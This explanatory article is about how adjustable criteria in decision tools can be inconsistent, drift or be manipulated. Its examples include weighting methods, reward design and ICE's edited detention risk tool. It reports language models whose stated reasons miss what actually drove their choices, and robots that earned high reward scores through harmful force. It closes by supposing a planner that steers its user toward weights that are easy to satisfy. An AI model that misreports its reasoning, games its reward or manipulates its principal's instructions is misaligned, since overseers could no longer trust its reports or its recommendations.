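Here d is how many levels A is above B on a criterion, and β is the weight that best explains the earlier choices. The revealed driver is the criterion whose β × d most favors the predicted option. This formula predicted 80% of new choices, so the models were fairly systematic. But the criterion a model named matched the revealed driver only 61% of the time. The match rate was also 61% when the model scored each criterion separately.

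Some of the mismatch comes from the formula. When it predicted the wrong option, its "driver" favored the option the model had rejected, so the model was unlikely to name that driver. Mismatches were also more common when two criteria counted almost equally. When Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the option actually chosen, the mismatch rate was 42% in these cases and 11% where one criterion clearly dominated. However, an option often beats its rival on only one or two criteria, so a model could match the driver fairly often by naming any point in favor of its choice.

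A further test avoids some of these problems. Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the criterion the model named differed from the revealed driver, and removed one or the other from the description. Removing the revealed driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the named criterion.

The hotel audit found a similar pattern. The reasons that models gave broadly matched the factors that influenced their choices, with rank correlations between 0.59 and 0.85, but no model mentioned list position in more than 0.7% of its reasons. Being first on the list raised a hotel's chance of recommendation by an average of 2.9 percentage points. Each extra dollar in price lowered it by 0.25 points, so being first had about the same effect as a price cut of $12 a night. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand had little effect on the models' choices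 overall.

Suppose an operator tells a model to give safety more weight, and the model then recommends drug B, citing its better safety record. The instruction may have changed the recommendation, or it may have changed only the stated reason for a recommendation the model would have made anyway. Freedman and Toni saw something like the second case in a hospital version of their task, where making two options equal on a criterion changed the model's stated reason more readily than its choice.

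A better check is to run the same cases with and without the edit and count how many recommendations change in each direction. The operator should also shuffle the order of the options, since an effect like the one in the hotel audit will never show up in the explanations. When a formula makes the choice, the operator can see which score decided it, though the model's written reason for that score may be no more reliable than its other explanations.

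### Trust in a model that shares one's priorities

McVay and colleagues tested whether people trust an AI set to their own priorities. They recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first made a series of triage decisions, which showed where they stood on the four attributes. They then saw decisions by an AI tuned to be close to them on those attributes, one tuned to be far from them, and an untuned baseline, and rated their trust in each.

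People trusted an AI more when its decisions were closer to their own, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once. Each correlation accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned AI or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation because even a slight preference can decide a forced choice.

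The study measured agreement, trust and delegation, but not what would happen to the patients, so it doesn't show that the aligned AI makes good decisions. A medic who wrongly favors their own unit will probably trust an AI that does the same. Two medics with opposite priorities could each trust an AI that the other would reject, and a wounded person, who doesn't set the criteria, would get different care depending on which medic was on duty.

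In the example from Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, the rules of engagement require medics to treat American and other casualties neutrally. The baseline cites the rules and treats the enemy. The AI with an ingroup bias target of 90 treats the soldier and gives the soldier's closer affiliation as the reason. It matches its target well, but the rules forbid that reason. Neutrality should be a hard limit here, but the formula has no hard limits.

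Experts who disagree about values in triage may still agree that a particular treatment would kill the patient. A test of outcomes could use simulated casualties whose survival depends on their care. The program has run virtual reality exercises, but these tested whether the attribute scores predicted what people did, such as whom they treated first.

### Shared decisions and shared reasons

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want an advisor to agree with their decision or with their reasons, since an advisor can do one without the other. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma.

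For someone who puts caring above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because it shows care for the friend. A second recommended the party as a way to build a reputation. A third recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. When asked which advisor they would consult, people picked the third, which shared their values but not their decision, 40% of the time. They picked the first, which shared both, 31% of the time and the second, which shared only their decision, 29% of the time.

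Park and colleagues suggest that people value an alternative view grounded in what they care about. The evidence is limited, because two of the three advisors recommended the same option and split its supporters, getting 60% of the choices between them. The researchers also inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some people who picked the third advisor may simply have agreed with its recommendation.

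The preference weakened when people considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or responding to an apology. Choices then shifted towards the advisor that shared both their values and their decision, although no advisor was a clear favorite. In this part of the study, people could also refuse all three, and did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the advisor, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

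The 85% figure for military participants reflects a preference between two AIs. Participants had no option to refuse both, so the figure doesn't show how many would have let either one decide.

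## How edits become inconsistent and how they can be repaired

Edits that make sense individually may not fit together. A cyclist may compare criteria in ways that contradict each other, or add a criterion that duplicates an existing one. Adding a new route to the list can change what the weights mean, and the cyclist's preferences may change by the end of the trip. Each of these problems can be repaired, but every repair has a drawback.

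### Comparisons that contradict each other

The Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights from comparisons between two criteria at a time. For each pair, the person says which criterion matters more and how many times more, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. Suppose some routes include a toll, so the planner also scores cost. The cyclist says that speed counts twice as much as safety, safety three times as much as cost, and speed twice as much as cost. The first two answers imply that speed counts six times as much as cost, which contradicts the third.

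The method arranges the answers in a matrix. Each entry is how many times as much the row's criterion counts as the column's:

| | Speed | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's main eigenvector, a set of numbers that keep the same proportions when the matrix multiplies them. The matrix scales them by its largest eigenvalue, λ. With three criteria, multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root of each product, and dividing each root by the sum of all three gives the same weights. Speed gets 48%, safety 35% and cost 17%.

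If the answers agreed perfectly, λ would equal the number of criteria, n. Here it is about 3.136 instead of 3. The consistency ratio compares this excess with the average for matrices filled in at random, which is about 0.58 for three criteria:

consistency ratio = [(λ − n) / (n − 1)] / 0.58 = 0.068 / 0.58 ≈ 0.12

A ratio of 0 means the answers don't contradict each other, and 1 means they are about as contradictory as random answers. The usual limit is 0.1, so this cyclist is slightly over it.

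The simplest repair is to ask again. Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney (2020), in *Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility*, describe a program in which a policy maker compares a lender's profit with two measures of fairness. When the ratio exceeds 0.1, the program asks for new ratings. This costs the person time, and the ratio does not show which answer was wrong. Changing any one of the cyclist's three answers by a single step brings it below 0.05, but the resulting weights differ:

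| Answer changed | Speed | Safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Speed counts 3 times as much as cost, instead of 2 | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Safety counts 2 times as much as cost, instead of 3 | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Speed counts the same as safety, instead of 2 times | 39% | 44% | 17% |

The last change makes safety the most important criterion. All three sets of answers pass the test, so passing is little evidence that the weights are right.

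### Repairing the matrix automatically

Finding the mistake gets harder as the list grows, since six criteria need 15 comparisons. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CritLens*, present a program that makes the repair itself. CritLens helps people choose products or hotels from written reviews. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 proposes the criteria and makes the first comparisons, and the user then drags bars to change the weights. After each drag, the program rebuilds the matrix:

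1. It divides the new weights by each other to get the ideal ratios.
2. It rounds each ratio to a whole number from 1 to 9, or to a fraction such as 1/3.
3. If rounding has pushed the consistency ratio above 0.1, it changes the entries that affect the ratio most, while keeping the matrix as close as it can to the ideal ratios.
4. It calculates the final weights from the repaired matrix.

Wu and colleagues round the ratios because people can check "3 times as important" more easily than "2.37 times". As a result, users do not get exactly the weights they asked for. If the cyclist drags speed, safety and cost to 50%, 30% and 20%, the ideal ratios are 1.67, 1.5 and 2.5. Rounding to the nearest step on the scale gives 2, 2 and 3, and the final weights are 54%, 30% and 16%.

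To test the repair, Wu and colleagues had the language model produce 117 matrices for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance. Only 57.3% of the matrices met the limit at first, but all 117 did after the repair. The average consistency ratio fell from 0.105 to 0.007.

That result is little evidence of whether the repair preserves intent. Any set of weights gives perfectly consistent ratios before rounding, so a program that rebuilds the matrix from weights should almost always pass. Wu and colleagues do not report how much the repaired comparisons differed from the originals. An average so far below the limit suggests that the program changed the comparisons more than it had to.

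When a user drags a bar, replacing the old comparisons is reasonable because the drag is the user's latest and most direct statement. Replacing them is riskier when the contradiction came from the user's own answers. With the cyclist's original weights of 48%, 35% and 17%, the same steps would replace the answer that speed counts twice as much as safety with one that the two count equally. The weights would become 44%, 39% and 17%, cutting speed's lead over safety by more than half.

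The contradiction may also reflect a real difference in priorities. Perhaps the cyclist was thinking of the commute when comparing speed with cost, and of weekend rides with a child when comparing safety with cost. Two separate profiles would then work better than one repaired matrix. If two people supplied the answers, the contradiction may be a disagreement that they need to discuss, and the repaired weights may suit neither of them.

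CritLens also lets users look for the source of a contradiction. In one case study, an expert was choosing a Paris hotel for a business trip, and the comparisons among the cost criteria had a ratio of 0.183. The program's diagram showed that cancellation flexibility was the main source. The expert changed one comparison in three steps, lowering the ratio to 0.080.

This keeps the decision with the person but requires more of them. Eight students who tried CritLens rated the diagram 3.9 out of 5 on average. Those who already knew the Analytic Hierarchy Process liked the diagram, while others found it abstract. The program shows the ratio in red above the limit and in green below it, so a user in a hurry could also change whichever answer turns the ratio green fastest.

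### A useless route that changes the winner

Edits to the list of options can cause trouble even when nobody touches the weights. Suppose the planner rescales the original scores so that the best of the three routes on each criterion gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With a weight of 0.55 on speed, route A, the direct road, beats route C, the quiet one. Then the planner finds route D, which scores 0 on speed and 0.2 on safety. D is slower than every other route and no safer than any of them, so nobody would take it, but it makes C the winner:

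| Route | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| B | 0.429 | 0.498 |
| C | 0.450 | 0.572 |
| D | | 0 |

C used to be the slowest route, so it scored 0 for speed. Now D scores 0 and C scores 0.22. The speed weight of 0.55 now covers a wider range of speeds, so each original point of speed counts for less. One such point was worth 1.22 points of safety before D was added and is now worth 0.95. Specialists call this rank reversal.

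People have argued for decades about whether such reversals are ever legitimate, especially in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, where adding an option can also cause them. Critics test a method by replacing a losing option with a worse one, which should not change the winner. The rescaled routes fail this test because replacing B with D also makes C win.

Defenders of the method, including Saaty, reply that people do judge options by what else is available. A distinctive jacket loses some of its appeal when the next shop is full of copies. A new option can also provide information. If D is on the list because the city has closed a nearby road, the cyclist might expect heavier traffic on A.

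In both examples, something the person cares about has changed, and the model can include it. The buyer can add rarity as a criterion, and the planner can lower A's safety score. Route D changes only the scale on which A and C are scored, so this reversal is an error.

Fixed scales prevent this. On the original scores, which do not depend on the list, A beats C by 0.585 to 0.515 with or without D. The drawback is that the developer must choose the ends of the scale before seeing the options. If the scale for travel time stops at 60 minutes and every longer trip scores 0, the planner cannot distinguish a 70-minute trip from a two-hour one. The alternative is to keep the moving scale and adjust the weight whenever the scale moves. Here a weight of 0.61 on speed would restore the old exchange rate, but few cyclists would know to set it.

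Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney build fixed units into the questions. Their policy maker compares $100 of profit per loan applicant with a 0.1 change in a fairness measure, such as the gap in approval rates between people under 26 and everyone else. The program divides each measure by its unit from the questions when it searches for the best lending rule, so finding a very bad rule during the search does not change what the weights mean. The units came from a random sample of possible rules, and the researchers had not yet tested whether people could answer such questions.

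### Counting the same quality twice

Suppose the cyclist gives speed 60 points and safety 40. On the original scores, A beats C by 0.62 to 0.48. The cyclist then adds light traffic as a criterion and gives it 30 points. Safety and light traffic now account for 70 of the 130 points, or 54% of the weight. If every route gets the same score for light traffic as for safety, C now beats A by 0.58 to 0.52.

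This resembles the bias that appears when a developer splits a criterion into parts. Here, though, the cyclist may have intended every number, and the error comes from adding two measures of the same thing.

Two criteria can have similar scores without being duplicates. If the cyclist wants light traffic only because it is safer, the new criterion should be removed. If the cyclist also enjoys quiet streets, the criterion should stay, and C may be the right recommendation. One way to find out is to ask whether the cyclist would prefer the quieter of two equally safe routes.

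Criteria that sound alike can also conflict. In the lending example, one fairness measure compares approval rates between age groups and the other compares error rates. When Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney put 82% of the weight on the approval-rate measure, the gap in approval rates fell to 0, but the gap in error rates was 0.14. With 82% on the error-rate measure, the gap in error rates fell to 0 and the approval gap was 0.08 in the older group's favor. Merging the two measures into one "fairness" criterion would hide this trade-off.

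When a new criterion overlaps an old one, one repair is to place it under the old one. In CritLens, criteria form a tree, and a sub-criterion's weight is its own share multiplied by its parent's weight. If the cyclist places light traffic under safety, the two share safety's 40%. This repair can fail when a criterion has two parents. Wu and colleagues give the example of noise, which affects how well a hotel guest sleeps. Some methods allow for such links, but they are considerably more complex.

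CritLens checks new suggestions for overlap with the existing criteria, but criteria can also overlap because of how they are scored. A printer's score for its scanner is the average star rating of the reviews that mention the scanner. Those stars rate the whole printer, so a one-star review about paper jams that mentions the scanner in passing lowers the scores for both. Wu and colleagues consider this acceptable because excerpts on one topic tend to have similar ratings. That similarity makes each average more stable, but complaints about paper jams can still lower the scanner's score.

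Another repair is to narrow the old criterion. *Evalet* (2025) describes a tool for inspecting how a language model grades texts. In its example, a user decides that wordplay should have its own criterion instead of counting towards creativity. The user marks some examples of wordplay for the grader to ignore under creativity, runs the evaluation again, and sees that wordplay no longer affects the creativity score. This requires finding the examples and grading everything a second time.

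A longer list of criteria is not necessarily better, even when each criterion is a simple pass-or-fail check. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) compared two programs that write checks for a language model's answers. SPADE chose its own criteria, while EvalGen let people choose them. SPADE's nine checks caught 49% of bad product descriptions and EvalGen's four caught 73%, and both sets wrongly rejected 39% of good ones. But the researchers picked EvalGen's criteria and also graded the descriptions, which probably helped EvalGen.

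### Changing priorities halfway through a plan

An edit can conflict with what the system has already done. Suppose a cyclist can take a direct road in 20 minutes or a quiet route in 30. After 10 minutes on the direct road, the cyclist raises the safety setting. Reaching the quiet route by a connecting street takes 6 minutes, and the rest of that route takes another 15. The trip now takes 31 minutes, including 10 in fast traffic. Taking the quiet route from the start would have been faster and safer.

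Switching may still be right. The cyclist has already spent the first 10 minutes, so the choice is between 10 more minutes in fast traffic and 21 minutes on quieter streets. The planner should compare the routes from the cyclist's current position, including any time needed to switch and ignoring the time already spent.

The waste grows when priorities change often, as they did for people with radio buttons in the MIT drone experiment. A drone that turns back halfway to a target has wasted the flight. A planner can limit this by switching only when the new plan is better by some minimum amount, but then some small edits that the operator meant will have no effect. If there is time, the planner can show the operator what a switch would waste and let them decide whether to make it.

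### Criteria that change as people see results

In the second part of their study, Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen to check a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Participants chose criteria and graded answers with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their grades.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

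The grades become inconsistent because the early ones follow one rule and the later ones another, and EvalGen tries to match them all. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade to an answer that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. That makes the grades agree with each other but not with what the person now thinks.

People can fix the inconsistency by grading the early answers again, as teachers do when they change a marking scheme partway through a pile of essays. This takes time, and EvalGen made it take longer because participants could not add a criterion during a run. They had to wait for all the checks to finish and then start over.

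Revised criteria can also fit the examples too closely. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners at IBM wrote criteria for a language model that judges summaries, emails and answers to staff questions. When participants had the model score texts one at a time, 37% of their changes made a definition more specific. Some criteria became so narrow that they worked for only one article. One required a summary to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, with its price and date.

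Other participants changed their own expected answers to match the model's, often after reading its explanations. One said, "The AI judge was more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric." That person may have noticed a real mistake or given in to a fluent explanation. Agreement rises in both cases, so a high rate of agreement does not show that the criteria are good.

Later tools are designed on the assumption that drift is normal. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, which helps people work out scoring rules from examples instead of asking for criteria at the start. People don't have to anticipate every problem, but their rules still depend on which examples they happen to see.

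### Criteria tuned to one system

The same thing happens to experts who design reward functions, the scores that a system learns to maximize in reinforcement learning. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same method for all eight self-driving papers whose researchers described their process. These researchers typically started with a weighted sum and adjusted the weights or criteria until the car drove acceptably.

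Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a small simulated world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent, a creature in this world, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the goal is to keep it fed for as many steps as possible. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and the rewards the agent receives for being hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

Of these experts, 68% overfit their rewards to their own algorithm or settings, meaning that other rewards would have worked better across a wider range of setups. The researchers also tested thousands of reward functions by computer. The ranking of these functions changed almost completely when the researchers changed the algorithm, its learning rate or the weight it gave to later rewards.

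The study also found that 53% of the experts wrote rewards that did not describe the task. They tended to rate how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for each step when the agent is fed and 0.8 when it is hungry but not thirsty. If the food and water are in opposite corners, the agent can earn more by standing at the water and drinking than by walking back and forth between them, even though the ratings look sensible.

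Operators can overfit in the same way. If a route planner underestimates hills, a cyclist may raise the weight on flat terrain until the routes feel right. When the developer corrects the hill data, the raised weight will make the planner start avoiding gentle slopes.

Automating the revisions does not solve this. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot with it, and revises it based on the results. Of 30 design choices meant to improve this loop, only four clearly helped. Extra rounds also brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted weights.

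Some robots scored well by doing things nobody would want. One robot meant to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the robots' behavior, and both co-wrote the paper, but this case is hard to dispute. The benchmark score did not penalize the force enough, so revising the reward to raise that score could not fix the problem.

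One repair is to test each revision on cases that are likely to expose its flaws. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that picks such cases for a self-driving car. Some looked easy. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Testing on these cases led to better rewards than testing on random or obviously difficult ones, though the experiment used simulated designers. Booth and colleagues also see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a designer's settings as a clue to what the designer wants.

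### Telling learning from drift

There is a good case that much of this revision is learning. In a case study by Wu and colleagues, a company's head of procurement used CritLens to choose printers for remote workers. The first list had 15 detailed criteria, but 41% of the review excerpts fitted none of them. Many of those excerpts complained about clogged printheads. Adding printhead reliability moved the second-ranked printer into first place. Someone buying printers would surely have wanted to know about the clogging from the start, so the new criterion corrected an omission. (The study did not follow up on how well the chosen printers worked.)

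To an observer, a change in standards can look just like learning. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had raters score the same item twice to tell the two apart. At Duke University, 63 researchers rated six AI-generated research ideas and one taken from a published paper. The team used these ratings to tune how the system selected ideas. About three weeks after the first round, the researchers again rated six AI-generated ideas along with the same published one, without having been told that it would return.

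On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, and the unchanged idea scored 0.44 points higher. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea leaves a fall of 0.16 points for the AI ideas (95% interval −0.77 to 0.45), so there was no sign of a lasting gain.

Zhang, Wang and Chen conclude that people's standards had shifted. The evidence for a general shift is weak, because the rise in the unchanged idea's score was not statistically significant. There is clearer evidence that individual ratings are noisy. One person's rating of the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their view had changed.

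The weight that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Priorities may therefore last longer than ratings. But the analysis estimated group average weights, so participants' changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

Before adopting a new criterion, an operator can use the same method, mixing some old cases with new ones, hiding the old grades and grading everything again. If the grades change only where the new criterion applies, and regrading a week later gives the same result, the operator has probably learned something. If all the grades have become more lenient, the standard has drifted. If some rise and others fall without a pattern, the change is mostly noise. This takes extra work, and people may remember the old cases.

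Even stable grades can reflect a standard that someone lowered to suit the model. The two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realized that a list with one stray word is still useful, or they may have given up on getting a clean list. It would help to ask whether they would still accept "most" if another model got every item right.

A written record makes these questions easier to answer later. *LLJ Cards* (2026) is a set of forms on which people who use language models as judges define each criterion and explain how they validated any new ones. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, and compare them to legal standards that courts keep refining as new cases arrive. If they are right, each grade and recommendation should be labeled with the version of the criteria that produced it, so that the operator can rerun old cases and see what a revision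 changes.

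## How adjustable criteria can be used to force a result

An operator can also pick the winner first and then look for criteria that produce it. Suppose a city official has to recommend one of the cyclist's three routes to the public and wants it to be route B, the road in between. No weights on speed and safety will make B win. So the official adds a third criterion, whether the route belongs to the city's planned cycle network. B scores 1 on it, and A and C score 0. With a weight of 0.1 on the new criterion and 0.45 on each of the others, the totals are:

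- A: 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495
- B: 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55
- C: 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.495

The result still looks like an impartial calculation because speed and safety carry 90% of the weight, every score is accurate, and the arithmetic is correct. Any weight above about 0.05 on the new criterion would have been enough to force this result. Even a route that scored 0 on both speed and safety would win if it alone met the new criterion and that criterion had a weight above 0.36.

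The new criterion may also be reasonable. An official who had always cared about the cycle network would enter the same numbers and get the same totals, so the totals do not show whether an official chose the criterion before or after choosing the route.

Hard limits can also force a result. If the official requires at least 0.3 on both speed and safety, which sounds moderate, only B qualifies. The most direct method is to remove an outcome from the system's possible recommendations. A US agency did this in 2017 with a program that affects hundreds of thousands of people a year.

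### The risk tool that stopped recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people while their cases are pending. ICE had introduced it nationwide by early 2013 and kept its method secret. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) made the method public after more than six years of records requests and litigation.

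The program first checks whether the law requires detention, as it does after certain crimes. For everyone else, the recommendation depended on two risk levels, each low, medium or high:

- Danger to the public: the number, severity and recency of a person's offenses, mostly from an FBI database.
- Risk of flight: originally, ties such as family, a stable address, property, permission to work and having a lawyer.

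The program also flagged vulnerabilities, such as serious illness or pregnancy. It then recommended release, detention with the chance of release on bond, detention without bond, or leaving the decision to a supervisor. An ICE officer recorded whether they agreed, and a supervisor made the final decision.

Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, list four ways ICE could change the recommendations, all of which it used: adjusting the points for each factor, the severity rating of each crime, the cutoffs between risk levels, and the recommendation attached to each combination of levels.

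The first big changes came under President Obama. Supervisors had often overridden the program, so in January 2014 ICE changed the scoring to bring it closer to their decisions. Some people whom the program had rated a low danger were now rated medium. In February 2015 ICE removed the bond recommendation. It also replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with the person's date of entry, so having a family and a fixed address no longer helped. The new factor matched the administration's policy of prioritizing recent arrivals for deportation. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the factors and the changes to them, but received none.

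On June 5, 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed the "release" recommendation, so the program could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed it to refer cases two-thirds less often. The program began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. As with route B before the official's edit, no score could make "release" win.

### What the change did

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by comparing decisions made just before June 5 with those made just after. People ICE arrested in early June were probably much like those arrested in late May, so a sudden change on that date suggests that the software caused it. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

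The design deals well with slow trends, such as a gradual change in who gets arrested. It cannot rule out something else that happened on the same day, such as a new instruction to officers. Hausman also could not separate the missing recommendation from changes to the flight-risk scores. (Hausman had earlier analyzed ICE data for people suing the agency, in the case described below.)

The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* cites a 2015 government report which found that by December 2013 the program recommended release only 0.6% of the time. If such recommendations were still that rare in 2017, the cut in referrals to supervisors probably reduced people's chances of release more than the loss of the release recommendation did.

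The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it had removed "release" to align the program with an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release". An ICE spokesperson added, "Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers." The spokesperson also said the program could still make recommendations on bond, a claim that conflicts with the records Evans and Koulish obtained.

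Officers formally had the final say. Before the change, they rejected the program's release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. After the change, they departed from detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. In one study of criminal courts that Hausman cites, judges overrode more than half of the detention recommendations they received. Unlike judges, who are independent, ICE officers answer to the supervisors who review their decisions.

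There is a reasonable case for letting the agency's leaders change the program. Voters had elected a president who promised stricter enforcement, and someone has to decide how much risk justifies detention. An adjustable tool lets a new government carry out its policy without new software. By that standard the edit worked very well, because it moved decisions in the direction the operator wanted.

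Critics object to how ICE made this change. For this group of people, federal rules require a decision on each individual's danger and flight risk, and a program that can never recommend release makes that decision in advance. The output was also still called a risk assessment, so an officer who saw "detain" could take it as a finding about the individual when it was largely a policy applied to everyone. Evans and Koulish go further, arguing that detention with no link to risk is unconstitutional. Hausman argues more narrowly that an agency should make a policy change through software as openly as it would make any other, which seems right whatever one thinks of the policy.

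### What the courts decided

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organization, sued on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had detained, alleging that the office had adopted a "no-release policy". ICE's lawyers denied that the policy existed, and did not argue that such a policy would be legal. They pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending charges.

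In the 2020 case *Velesaca v. Wolf*, federal judge Hellerstein found that the policy probably did exist. The share of people with criminal records could not explain a sudden fall in releases unless that share had also risen suddenly, which ICE had not shown. Among people whom the program rated low on both danger and flight risk, the share detained without bond had risen from 53% to 96%. The table gives the figures for all the cases in the data, and its last row comes from a later ruling.

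| New York office | Released | Offered bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | under 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The program cannot explain all of this. ICE used it nationwide, yet releases in New York fell much further than the five points Hausman measured. Koulish and Evans found that officers had begun rejecting the program's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the edit. In New York, the software seems to have formalized an existing practice and then made it harder to reverse.

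Hellerstein ordered the New York office to stop using any release practices stricter than those from before June 6, 2017. That December, a court filing by the NYCLU (2020) reported that ICE was still using the 2017 version of the program. The two sides settled in March 2022, and ICE admitted no wrongdoing. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order of Dismissal and Settlement* (2022) bars the New York office from adopting a blanket no-release policy but leaves ICE free to change the program. It also shows that the program, which had been edited to fit the previous administration's policy, still could not recommend release more than a year after President Biden took office.

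In August 2025 Hellerstein ruled that the New York office was violating the settlement. According to Newsday, the judge found that the office had not changed its practices "in any measurable way". Biden was president for most of the period in question.

A newer policy bypasses the program. In 2025 the government began holding some people without any chance of bond, based on a new reading of immigration law. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in a case that the NYCLU helped bring. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against mandatory detention by September 2026, but that the Supreme Court may make the final decision. If the policy survives, the risk levels will not matter for the people it covers.

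### One exaggerated score in a group

ICE controlled the whole program, but when a group sets the scores, one member can sometimes force a result by misreporting what they think. Suppose five committee members rate two routes from 0 to 10, and the route with the higher average wins.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7.0 |
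| Route B | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

Member 5 slightly prefers B but reports 0 for A and 10 for B. This lowers A's average to 5.8 and raises B's to 7.0, so B wins.

A simple detection method measures how far each person's scores are from the average of everyone else's. Here the others give A an average of 7.25, so a score of 0 stands out. But member 5 could also make B win, by 6.8 to 6.6, by reporting 4 for A and 9 for B, and neither score is more than 3.3 points from the others' average. A cutoff strict enough to catch those scores would also catch people who honestly disagree. If two members exaggerate together, each makes the other look less unusual.

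Some methods instead track behavior over several rounds. Palomares, Martínez and Herrera (2014), in *A Consensus Model to Detect and Manage Noncooperative Behaviors in Large-Scale Group Decision Making*, group participants' opinions to find people who will not move towards agreement, then reduce those people's influence. This can catch someone who is holding out for a favorite, but it can also reduce the influence of the one engineer who knows that the bridge on route A is closing. A patient manipulator can also give way a little in each round and still shift the result in their favor.

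The committee can also limit the effect of exaggeration by using the median (the middle score) instead of the average. A then wins by 7 to 6 whatever member 5 reports, and two members exaggerating together could not change that either. In a closer contest, though, one person could still change the result. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when three or more options can win, any voting rule that doesn't use chance either gives one person the whole decision or sometimes rewards someone for misreporting their preferences.

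The person who sets the weights can change the result without changing anyone's scores. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, show how to calculate the weights that give an option a desired rank, and the range of ranks each option can reach. Both manipulators and auditors could use this calculation. If changing the weights alone can put any of six options first, the committee should know that before it lets the chair choose the weights.

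### Options built to fit the criteria

People outside the system can also change its recommendations without changing any settings. Because OpenTripPlanner relies on volunteers' street labels, a resident who wants fewer cyclists on their street could label it as sand. The planner would then send cyclists elsewhere, and those who checked their own weights would find nothing wrong.

Sellers have a stronger motive. A hotel that learned how much language models favor an eco-certificate, as in the experiment described earlier, could buy the cheapest certificate and leave its boilers as they were. It could also replace the boilers and earn the certificate, in which case the criterion would have done some good. Only a measure the hotel was not aiming at, such as its gas bill, would show which it had done.

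A criterion tends to become less useful when many people know about it and can easily satisfy it. To limit this, operators can use several measures of the same quality, check some options by hand, or change the measures from time to time. Keeping the criteria secret also makes them harder to exploit, but it hides mistakes and abuses. In ICE's case, secrecy prevented little cheating, since nobody can change their date of entry or criminal record after an arrest.

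### A system that influences its own instructions

The system itself may have an incentive to change what its operator asks for. A route planner might learn a cyclist's weights and be rewarded for finding a route that scores highly under them. It can then raise its score either by finding a better route or by leading the cyclist to state weights that are easier to satisfy.

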